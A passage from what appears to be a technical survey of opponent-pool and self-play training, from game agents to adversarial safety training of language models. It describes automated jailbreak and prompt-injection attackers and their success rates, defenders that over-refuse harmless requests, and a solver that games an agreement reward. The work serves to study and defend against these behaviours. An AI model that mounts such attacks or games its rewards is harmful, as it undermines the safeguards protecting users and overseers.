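Equal weights did worst in every test, presumably because early policies that had never learned to handle keys or traffic stayed in use. The evidence for equilibrium weights over the latest policy is weaker. The two tied in all three mazes. They were 9 percentage points apart in the driving test, but with two runs and standard deviations of 9 and 5 points, that gap could be chance. The test mazes were also much simpler than the training mazes.

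The equilibrium mixture has a clearer advantage in the training environments. The latest policy tended to do worse in older environments, while the mixture maintained its performance as the set of environments grew. In one run, however, the latest maze policy already had the highest average of any single policy, so there was little forgetting to prevent. Each run creates its own environments, so Sygkounas and colleagues report the two runs separately instead of averaging them.

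Unlike in PSRO, a new policy in this procedure responds only to the newest environment, not to an equilibrium mixture of all the environments so far. The weights preserve old skills by keeping old policies in use, but they don't train any single policy to handle all the environments.

As with the forces on the walking robot, the opponent needs a limit, because an unsolvable environment would always minimise the success rate. The language model therefore has to build environments using functions that guarantee a solution exists.

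One experiment supports increasing the difficulty in steps. The language model consistently failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment without earlier policies to build on. But it had a limited number of revisions, so the steps may have helped partly by allowing more attempts.

### Current and past opponents in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Two large projects from 2019 combined self-play with a growing pool of past opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the program that beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. The pool gained a new version every ten iterations. Each version had a quality score that fell when it lost to the learner, so the program gradually stopped choosing versions the learner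 could already beat.

OpenAI then let the public play against the finished program, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so a few people found ways to beat it.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the full game of StarCraft II, added opponents trained to find weaknesses in other agents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents are the ones the project meant to deploy. Main exploiters train only to beat the current main agents. League exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

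A main agent divided its games as follows:

| Opponent | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Itself, in self-play | 35% |
| All past players in the league, with harder ones drawn more often | 50% |
| Past main agents it could no longer beat, and past main exploiters | 15% |

Harder players were drawn using the (1 − p)² rule described earlier. The last 15% of games targeted forgetting. If the agent had no suitable opponents for these, it played more self-play games instead.

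The league added a frozen copy of each main agent at regular intervals. It added a frozen copy of a main exploiter once the exploiter won more than 70% of its games against the main agents, or after a time limit. The exploiter then returned to its starting policy, which had learned by imitating human players, and searched for a new weakness. The main agents practised against the strategies the exploiters found, so testing against new adversaries was part of training.

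AlphaStar reached the top league on the game's public servers, above 99.8% of active human players. Later attacks on Go programs show why exploiters are useful, but training many agents just to find the main agents' mistakes takes a lot of computation.

### Alternating blocks

The smallest pool contains only the opponent's latest version. Pinto and colleagues used such a pool in 2017, training the walking robot and its adversary in turns. Recent work on attackers and defenders uses the same procedure, whose main setting is the length of each turn, or block.

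In the xy game, k steps of size η against a frozen opponent have the same effect as one step of size kη, because the opponent's value doesn't change. With η = 0.1 and blocks of ten steps, players who start at (1, 1) pass through (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, 0), then return to (1, 1). With blocks of 20 steps, each player has time to reach a best response. One switches from always heads to always tails, then the other does the same, and both are fully predictable at the end of every block. If x and y had no limits, play would spiral outwards with blocks of more than 20 steps.

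Even in these cases, the policies saved at the end of each block average to a 50/50 mix of the two actions. A developer who has to use long blocks can therefore reduce the problem by keeping old opponents instead of replacing them.

Short blocks do no harm in the xy game because each player knows the slope exactly. In real training, the learner must estimate it from a limited number of episodes, and a very short block may end before the learner finds a response. Its value estimates also have less time to adjust to the new opponent. With one update per block, freezing the opponent provides little of the intended stability.

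*Learning to Attack and Defend* includes a rare direct test of block length. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker against a frozen model, then alternates between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. The paper tests versions that each change one component, running each for 300 training steps with three random seeds. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the final defender on four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across seeds.

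| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step blocks, trained attacker | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% |
| One-step blocks, trained attacker | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% |
| Ten-step blocks, untrained attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |

One-step blocks did slightly worse than ten-step blocks on three benchmarks and matched them on the fourth. The largest gap, on DAN, is 5.3 points, but its standard error is about 4.8 points with three seeds per version, so the test doesn't establish that ten steps are better than one. The test also didn't include blocks of 50 or 100 steps, so it doesn't measure the effect of making blocks too long.

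The attacker's starting strength seems to matter more. When the attacker wasn't trained beforehand, average attack success rates against the defender rose on every benchmark, and results on WildJailbreak varied widely between seeds. The researchers explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones, so the defender quickly dominates and then has little to learn from. In single runs, a defender trained against an attacker with 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion also did better on all four benchmarks, but it complied with only 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 95.6%.

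### What the attacker brings to each new block

Refreshing the attacker helps most when the new version tries something different, but AdvGRPO's attackers tended to settle on a few ways of framing a request. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps against a frozen model, GPT-4.1. One had no special treatment, one received a bonus for less predictable word choices, and the third used a method that balances the updates to keep predictability roughly constant.

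| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Average distance between attacks on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Bonus for unpredictable words | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| Balanced updates | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but less successful, and a larger bonus made them incoherent. The researchers read samples and found that the bonus mostly changed the surface details of the same approach. They conclude that the attacker needs a reward for changing its strategy rather than only its wording, but they haven't tested one.

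This narrowness may have limited the defender. In the main run with the larger attacker, the success rate on WildGuardTest fell from 23.7% to 1.7%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests adding outside jailbreaks to the defender's training, which would make the pool more varied even if the attacker stayed narrow.

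*MAGIC* uses 15-step blocks, starts with the defender and gives both sides the same number of updates. Its attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting techniques. The researchers compare the full method with a version in which the attacker stays frozen after this initial training, but they don't compare different block lengths.

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded (WildJailbreak) | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests accepted | Ordinary harmless requests accepted (XSTest) |
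|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, alternating blocks | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, frozen attacker | 2.8% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, alternating blocks | 28.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

Attacks succeeded more often against the defenders trained with a refreshed attacker, which seems to contradict the Self-RedTeam and CODEL results. However, the defenders trained with a frozen attacker also refused many more harmless requests, and that caution blocks attacks too. The attacker in this method rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, so refreshing it gives the defender new practice at telling harmless requests from real attacks.

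These figures can't show whether the defender became better at making that distinction or only less cautious. A fair test would adjust both defenders until they accepted the same share of harmless requests, then compare how often attacks on each one succeeded. The refreshed Qwen defender also did better on ordinary instructions, scoring 33.2% against a reference model while the frozen version scored 23.5%, which is some evidence of a real benefit.

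### When to refresh the pool

The simplest rule is a fixed schedule, such as every ten steps in AdvGRPO or every 15 in *MAGIC*. It needs no extra measurements, and the developer knows in advance how much compute it will take. But the right interval depends on how fast each side learns, which changes during training. The only evidence here for a particular interval is the inconclusive comparison of one and ten steps.

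A plateau rule refreshes the pool when the learner stops improving against it. The developer has to run enough games to tell a plateau from noise. If the learner wins about half its games, two measurements of 400 games each can differ by 7 percentage points by chance. Detecting a change of 5 points takes about 770 games per measurement, and a change of 2 points takes about 4,800. It is also sensible to cap the length of each phase, as AlphaStar did for its exploiters, in case the rule never triggers.

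The CODEL experiment gives this rule some indirect support, because after three rounds its defender had little left to learn from a fixed set of attacks.

AdvGRPO uses a plateau in the attacker's reward to decide when to stop training, rather than when to replace the opponent. The researchers keep the defender from that point because further training might only fit it more closely to a narrow attacker. This reasoning is plausible, but they don't compare that checkpoint with earlier or later ones.

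A plateau between two opponents also doesn't mean that the defender is secure. In *MAGIC*, results between attackers and defenders from different stages of training gradually stabilised, which the researchers interpret as an equilibrium. But one of the automated attack methods they tried later still succeeded against the Qwen defender in 55% of cases, down from 75% before training.

Another result suggests that the defender had adapted to the attacker it trained with. Against the original Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded 58% of the time and an untrained one 37%. Against the trained defender, the trained attacker lost this advantage, succeeding 9.0% of the time compared with 10.5% for the untrained one.

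Developers can catch this kind of specialisation by testing the learner against held-out opponents. They refresh the pool when the learner improves against it but stalls or gets worse against the held-out opponents, a gap like the one in the CoER experiments. None of the studies here compares this rule with refreshing the pool on a schedule.

A developer might combine these rules by checking for a plateau at regular intervals, refreshing early if held-out results get worse, and setting a maximum phase length. Whatever triggers the refresh, adding opponents is safer than replacing them, because the learner may forget how to handle opponents it no longer faces.

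Developers of deployed agents have also begun to refresh their attackers, sometimes because a new attack was discovered rather than because of a training curve. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to find text that could hijack its web-browsing agent. The attacker can try an attack in a simulator, see how the agent would react, and revise it. After it found a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trained an updated agent against them and released it to users. The announcement doesn't test this loop, so it doesn't show how much a refresh improves the agent's resistance to attacks the automated attacker hasn't found.

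Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) describes a similar effort, which continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against successive versions of the model. Unlike a game-playing agent, a deployed model has to pass other safety and quality tests before each release, so developers may find new attacks much faster than they can release a model trained against them.

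## Letting opponents learn continuously

When both sides update at every step, the learner always faces a current opponent, but play can circle or spiral outwards, as it did in the xy game. Several methods change the update to damp this motion. Most have guarantees only for two-player zero-sum games.

### Damping the circle

Giving the players different learning rates is the simplest change, but no choice of rates stops the spiral in the unbounded xy game. If x moves in steps of size a and y in steps of size b, the quantity bx² + ay² grows by a factor of 1 + ab at every step.

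Unequal rates do help once the strategies have limits. Suppose x has a step size of 0.001 and y has a step size of 0.1, both stay between −1 and 1, and play starts at (1, 1). While x is positive, y stays at 1, so x falls to zero after 1,000 steps. After that, x stays within about 0.1 of zero, its equilibrium value, while y keeps swinging between 1 and −1. The fast player, y, reacts before x has moved far from zero, which keeps the slow player's exploitability low. A developer who wants a robust defender should therefore let the attacker learn faster. The half-learning-rate arm in Tava's experiment slowed the attacker instead.

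In extragradient methods, each player takes a trial step, calculates the slope at the point the two trial steps reach, then returns to the starting point and uses that slope for the real step. In the xy game, this multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any step size η between 0 and 1. Optimistic methods get a similar effect without the trial step by using twice the current slope minus the previous one.

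A third approach adds a pull towards a reference policy. If the reference is x = y = 0 and the pull has strength τ, the updates become

x ← x − η(y + τx)

y ← y + η(x − τy)

Each step then multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ητ)² + η², which is 0.9704 when η = 0.1 and τ = 0.2.

| Update (η = 0.1) | Slopes each player calculates per step | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps, relative to the start |
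|---|---|---|
| Plain simultaneous steps | 1 | 1.64 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.61 |
| Pull towards equilibrium, τ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 |

The pull also works better when the slopes are estimated from play and are therefore noisy. Suppose every slope has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With extragradient steps, play ends up at a typical distance of 0.71 from equilibrium, and reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 doesn't help, because the inward motion and the effect of the noise both shrink with η². With the pull, the same reduction cuts the typical distance from 0.41 to 0.11. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* likewise finds that a standard optimistic method may fail to converge when the feedback is noisy.

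### The bias a pull introduces

The table makes the pull toward the reference look more effective than it is, because the reference it used was already the equilibrium. In practice, the developer doesn't know the equilibrium, and play settles somewhere between it and the reference.

Suppose the reference for both players in matching pennies is to show heads every time, so x = y = 1. With τ = 0.2, play settles at x = −0.15 and y = 0.23, which is 0.28 from equilibrium. Lowering τ to 0.05 reduces this distance to 0.07, but steps of 0.1 are then slightly too large for play to converge. With steps of 0.05 it converges, but it takes about 1,200 steps to make the progress that previously took 100.

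For a language model, the pull is usually a KL penalty, and the reference is the model before training. If a defender maximises its reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, its best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and training gives a reward of 1 for the safe answer and 0 for the harmful one. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the safe answer 99.96% of the time. With β = 1, it gives the safe answer only 23% of the time. The penalty can therefore preserve the behaviour that training is meant to remove.

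The attacker and defender can have different penalties for moving away from a reference model. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a coefficient of 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender. Its attackers still settled on a few ways of framing a request, so the penalty doesn't guarantee varied attacks.

Weakening the pull gradually can reduce the bias, and so can moving the reference. Regularised Nash dynamics trains until play settles, makes the resulting policies the new references, and repeats. In the example with τ = 0.2, this reduces the distance to equilibrium from 1.41 to 0.28, then to 0.05 and 0.01. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) used the method to train DeepNash in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see what each other's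 pieces are.

The reference can also follow the policy continuously. If each player in the xy game is pulled with strength 0.2 towards a slow average of its own past policies, and that average moves 1% of the way to the current policy at every step, play converges to the true equilibrium. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the starting distance remains.

Averaging the opponent instead can make matters worse. If each player responds to a slow average of the other, and that average also moves 1% per step, the distance grows more than tenfold in 100 steps, compared with 1.64-fold under plain updates. The average lags behind the real opponent, so each player responds to a position the other has already left. The equal-weight average in fictitious play avoids this in the long run because, unlike an average with a fixed memory, it changes more and more slowly.

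Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, build on a related method for language models called Nash mirror descent. At each update, the model learns to give answers that a judge prefers to those of a mixture of its current policy and the reference. The mixture gives each answer a probability proportional to

(current probability)^α × (reference probability)^(1 − α)

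With two possible answers and α = 0.5, if the current policy gives one answer 90% of the time and the reference gives it 50% of the time, the mixture gives it 75% of the time. Sampling whole answers from this mixture is impractical because computing the exact probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer, so developers approximate it, for example with a slow-moving average of the model's weights.

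### Where the guarantees stop

The main result on unequal learning rates is from Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. They study two-player zero-sum games with many states, in which each player sees the state and its own actions and rewards, but not the other's policy. If both players use policy gradients and one learns slowly enough, the slow player's policies are close to optimal against a best-responding opponent, on average over training. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the size of the game and the required accuracy.

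The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over training, so that player's last policy may not be good. The proof also assumes enough exploration, a game that has some chance of ending at every step, and a separate table entry for every state and action, which a neural network policy doesn't have.

Magnetic mirror descent has a guarantee for the latest policy. Sokota, D'Orazio, Kolter and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. If q(a) is the current estimated payoff of action a, the update is

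new(a) ∝ [current(a) × reference(a)^(ητ) × exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + ητ))

With small enough steps and exact payoffs, the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, as in the xy game. But this is the equilibrium of the game with the pull added, so the policy can still be exploitable in the original game. The evidence for the neural network version comes from experiments, not from this proof.

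Nash mirror descent has a similar proof for its latest policy, again for a table of probabilities. Games between attackers and defenders raise a further difficulty. Paulus and colleagues prove that their preferred version has a single equilibrium, because the defender has one best policy for each prompt, whatever prompts the attacker tends to write, so the players have no reason to circle.

However, the proof gives the defender information that it lacks in training. The attacker rewrites a seed request, which is either harmful or harmless, as a prompt. The best policy in the proof depends on both the seed and the prompt, but the defender in training sees only the prompt. If the same prompt could come from either kind of seed, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each kind, so the best answer changes as the attacker learns.

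### Regularised self-play compared with population methods

Many researchers have assumed that simple self-play is unsuitable for games with hidden information, because the latest policy may cycle. They therefore developed more elaborate methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation, which was developed largely for poker. Rudolph, Lichtlé, Mohammadpour and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*.

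They compared such methods with generic policy-gradient methods in five games, including versions of noughts and crosses in which the players can't see each other's marks. The games are large by the standards of this research but small enough to calculate the exploitability of each final policy exactly, without relying on a trained adversary. Over thousands of training runs, the more elaborate methods did not outperform the policy-gradient ones.

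The policy-gradient methods in the comparison include a reward for unpredictability, usually called an entropy bonus. Up to a constant, this is equivalent to a pull towards choosing every action with equal probability, so the result supports regularised self-play rather than undamped self-play. The bonus needs tuning because the policy keeps cycling if the bonus is too small and stays too random if it is too large.

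Sokota worked on both magnetic mirror descent and the re-evaluation, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The findings also come from the kind of game where damping has the most theoretical support. They don't show that one regularised learner is enough in a game like full StarCraft II, where a player may never discover an important strategy without help. A population also has uses that exploitability doesn't measure, such as providing varied opponents for other learners. Still, regularised self-play takes little enough compute that developers of two-player zero-sum agents should try it before building a population.

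### Joint training of an attacker and a defender

AdvGame, the method in Paulus and colleagues' paper, applies several of these ideas to language models. The attacker and defender are separate models that both update at every step. For each seed request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender gives two answers to each. A judge compares the answers in pairs instead of scoring each one alone. It picks the more helpful answer if the request is harmless, and the answer that better redirects the user to safe, related information if the request is harmful.

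AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the game is not zero-sum. If the attacker were rewarded simply for lowering the defender's score, it could succeed by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good redirection. A second check rejects prompts that change the meaning of the original request.

The attacker also trains against a slightly better defender than the current one, because the judge compares two attacks using only the defender's preferred answer to each. Like an optimistic step, this anticipates how the opponent will change. Paulus and colleagues found that it slightly improved the final defender.

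They compared two kinds of update. The preference-based update makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one, measured against the original model, and can use answers that another model wrote. The group-relative update, GRPO, needs a numerical score for each answer and works best when the current policy generated the answers. The table gives the attack success rates for the Qwen2.5-7B defender.

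| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Preference-based, full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full method with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full method with separately scored answers | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full method without slow averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Group-relative | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
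| Group-relative with slow averaging | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

A learning attacker helped, but less than the other components. Holding the attacker fixed raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6% and barely changed it on HarmBench. Removing the slow averaging raised the WildJailbreak rate by 41 percentage points. The "fixed" attacker still trained, but only to write its prompts in the required format, so it was nearly but not completely frozen. Paulus and colleagues report one value per version, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

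With slow averaging, slowly changing copies of both models generate the training examples. This improved the preference-based method but made the group-relative method so much worse that more attacks succeeded on DAN than before training. This makes sense if the group-relative method needs up-to-date samples. In the xy game, averaging also helped or harmed depending on where in the update it was applied.

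The full method also returns the averaged copies at the end of training, so part of their advantage could come from averaging the final weights rather than from more stable training. Evaluating the current and averaged weights from the same run would separate the two effects. The paper is also unclear about how fast the copies change, which matters for reproducing the method. It gives a decay rate of 0.95, which usually means that a copy keeps 95% of its old weights at each step, but under the printed formula it would keep only 5%.

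The ranking of the two updates was less clear with Llama-3.1-8B. The group-relative defender had lower attack success rates than the preference-based defender, at 1.7% versus 7.4% on HarmBench, 1.5% versus 6.4% on WildJailbreak, and 0.3% versus 42.0% on DAN. But it accepted only 45.6% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 69.9% for the preference-based defender and 98.8% before training. Paulus and colleagues attribute the preference-based defender's drop in acceptance to an attacker that wrote too narrow a range of difficult harmless requests.

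With the preference-based Qwen defender, the success rates of the two adaptive attack methods that write readable prompts fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. A third method, which adds unreadable strings of characters, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. The KL penalty that stabilises training also keeps the training attacker's prompts close to ordinary language, so the defender gets little practice against such strings.

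### One model in both roles, or two

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses the same weights for the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues object that the two roles can interfere with each other. For example, the model might learn to refuse when it should be writing attacks, which would leave the defender with little practice. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe to deploy.

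The two roles can interfere with each other because they change the same parameters. If the attacker's update would raise a weight by 0.3 and the defender's would lower it by 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1, which is a third of the change the attacker needed and in the wrong direction for the defender.

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which La Malfa and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this by freezing a common base model and training a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each role. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured the two roles' gradients and found that they conflicted when a single model learned both roles. Separate adapters prevent this because each role's updates change different parameters. The conflict reappeared when the researchers projected the two adapters' updates onto the full model's weights, but it doesn't affect training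 because the base model is frozen.

The measurement confirms that interference exists, but not that it makes the final defender worse. Gradients from two useful tasks can conflict even when a model benefits from learning both. Separate adapters also don't remove the circling, because the attacker's policy still determines which prompts the defender sees. Play in the xy game spirals even though x and y are separate parameters.

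The group-relative version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but the comparison is rough because AdvGame uses separate models and a different reward for the attacker.

| Qwen2.5-7B defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, shared weights | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame, group-relative, separate weights | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 93.6% |
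| AdvGame, preference-based, separate weights | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |

Separating the models and changing the reward coincided with a large improvement on WildJailbreak, small improvements elsewhere, and more refusals of harmless requests. Most of AdvGame's advantage on HarmBench and DAN appeared only with the preference-based version. A direct test of separate weights would compare them with shared weights, using the same reward, update and amount of practice for each role. Without that test, the best-supported reason for separate weights is that the developer can discard the attacker before releasing the defender.

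### When the whole pool learns

A pool of learning opponents should in principle combine variety with adaptation, but the opponents may all learn the same thing. Suppose several opponents face the rock-paper-scissors player described earlier, who plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. One opponent starts by playing paper 80% of the time and another starts by playing scissors 80% of the time, and each splits the remaining 20% evenly between the other two moves.

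Both opponents use multiplicative weights, which multiply each move's starting probability by the exponential of its accumulated payoff times the learning rate, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Rock earns 0.4 per game, paper loses 0.4 and scissors breaks even. Once the learning rate times the number of games reaches 10, the first opponent plays rock 98% of the time and the second 87%. The distance between their action distributions has fallen from 0.7 to 0.11. Their starting points now make little difference because both opponents have the same reward and the same target.

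Opponents that converge in this way become duplicates, and their shared strategy makes up a growing share of the pool. The learner then adapts to that strategy, and the whole pool may move on to the next one together. Training behaves as if there were only one opponent, even though the developer is running several. In larger games, opponents with different starting points may reach different local solutions, which would preserve some variety.

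The resources needed also grow quickly as learning opponents are added. By the earlier estimate for fully trained models with 8 billion parameters, ten learning opponents need about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, compared with 160 for ten frozen ones. Small adapters on a shared base model reduce the memory needed, but each opponent still needs its own experience. Ten attackers and ten defenders also form 100 possible pairings, and the results for all of them are out of date once all twenty policies have updated.

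The theoretical guarantees can still hold with more than two learners. One example is a matrix game in which the learner faces one opponent at a time, each pairing is zero-sum, and the opponents never interact. The learner's payoff then depends only on the opponents' average policy, so the pool acts like a single opponent. A player's average regret is how much more it would have earned per game with the best fixed move. If every player uses a learning rule whose average regret approaches zero, the learner's average play and the pool's still approach equilibrium.

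That argument fails when three or more players affect each other's payoffs. Making the total zero-sum doesn't help, because any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' combined payoff. Finding an equilibrium is therefore as hard as in a general two-player game. Rewarding opponents for differing from each other, to keep them from converging, also makes their payoffs depend on each other, so it can remove the guarantee.

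Among the pools described earlier, the adversary populations in simulated control shared one objective, while AlphaStar's league gave some agents different targets.

The largest recent attempt is GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe as an attacker trained against many defenders that learn at the same time. OpenAI built it to find prompt injections, instructions hidden in the text or files that an agent reads. Each training episode has four main steps:

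1. The program draws a task and one defender from the population, then chooses a place in the task where the attacker can insert text, such as one search result.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on that defender and revises them.
3. It submits a final attack, which earns nothing if it breaks the rules of the scenario.
4. The defender continues its task from that point, and both models update. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defender for resisting it and finishing the task.

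With one attacker and many defenders, the number of pairings grows only linearly with the number of defenders. The attacker can also test attacks before submitting one, so it can tailor its attack to the defender it has drawn instead of finding a single attack that works on average. Wallace and colleagues designed the population of defenders to keep the attacker from overfitting to one defender's quirks.

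GPT-Red's developers report that training was stable and that the attacker changed its strategies as the defenders improved. GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than human testers in scenarios it wasn't trained on. But it also had a search tool and a training run on the scale of OpenAI's largest, which few other developers could afford, so this comparison doesn't show how much the population contributed.

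OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Over the previous six months, it had used a series of earlier attackers in the same way for each new production model since GPT-5.2. The attacker's training run, in which opponents learn continuously, is therefore part of a slower cycle in which each production model trains against the strongest attacker available at the time.

### A warning from task-proposer training

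Two learners can also fail without circling. In another kind of joint training, a proposer writes problems, a solver tries to answer them, and both learn from the results. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles. The proposer wrote short Python programs with inputs, and the solver predicted what each program would print.

Pu and colleagues varied the rewards and the rule for admitting problems to training. A strict gate ran each problem's program twice and admitted the problem only if the program worked and gave the same output both times. Without the gate, any readable problem entered the training pool. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on what share of its 16 answers to a problem agreed. The proposer earned more when the solver's accuracy was lower. Pu and colleagues measured that accuracy against either the true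 output or the output the proposer had claimed for the program.

The solver predicted about 14% of outputs correctly before training. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Its own claim | True output | Not tested | 0.6% |

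Without the gate, the agreement reward led the solver to give the same wrong answer every time. Once all 16 answers match, each earns the maximum reward of 1, so their advantages are zero and training no longer corrects the solver. This happened faster when the proposer used the true outputs than when it used its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the cleaner problems produced with true outputs made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer.

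Rewarding the solver for true outputs didn't prevent collapse either, because the pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run. The researchers repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language whose programs always give the same output. Solvers rewarded for true outputs then stayed close to their starting accuracy without the gate, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

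This is a useful analogy for attackers and defenders, but the game is not zero-sum, because both sides can gain at once. In the run where the proposer's reward used true outputs and the solver's used agreement, the solver's agreement approached 100% while its accuracy approached zero. Both rewards were then close to their maximum of 1, since the proposer's is 1 minus the accuracy, but the system had become useless.

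The failure is also a stable state rather than a cycle. Damping can help two learners settle, but it doesn't determine whether they settle on useful behavior. All the runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which didn't prevent the collapse.

Attacker-defender training also uses gates. AdvGame rejects prompts that change the original request, and GPT-Red gives no reward for invalid attacks. These checks rely at least partly on language models, which make mistakes, so it matters how many invalid inputs can get through before training suffers. Pu and colleagues tested this by admitting a set share of the programs that should have failed the gate, while rewarding the solver for agreement. When the gate let through 20% of these programs, final accuracy was still 65%. At 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%, although an average over a broader set of tests stayed near its starting level.

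The problem appeared earlier in the training data. With only 5% leakage, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy hardly changed. In another run, test accuracy dropped much more after 5% leakage was introduced at step 150, reaching 48% at step 500 compared with 69% under the strict gate. Because 5% leakage from the start had only a small effect on test accuracy, chance may explain part of this larger drop.

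These thresholds come from one small model and one kind of task, so they don't carry over to safety training. Developers can still use the detection method there by having people, or a stronger judge that plays no part in training, score a sample of the training episodes. If the reward keeps rising while the independent scores don't, the two models may be improving only by the training judge's standards.
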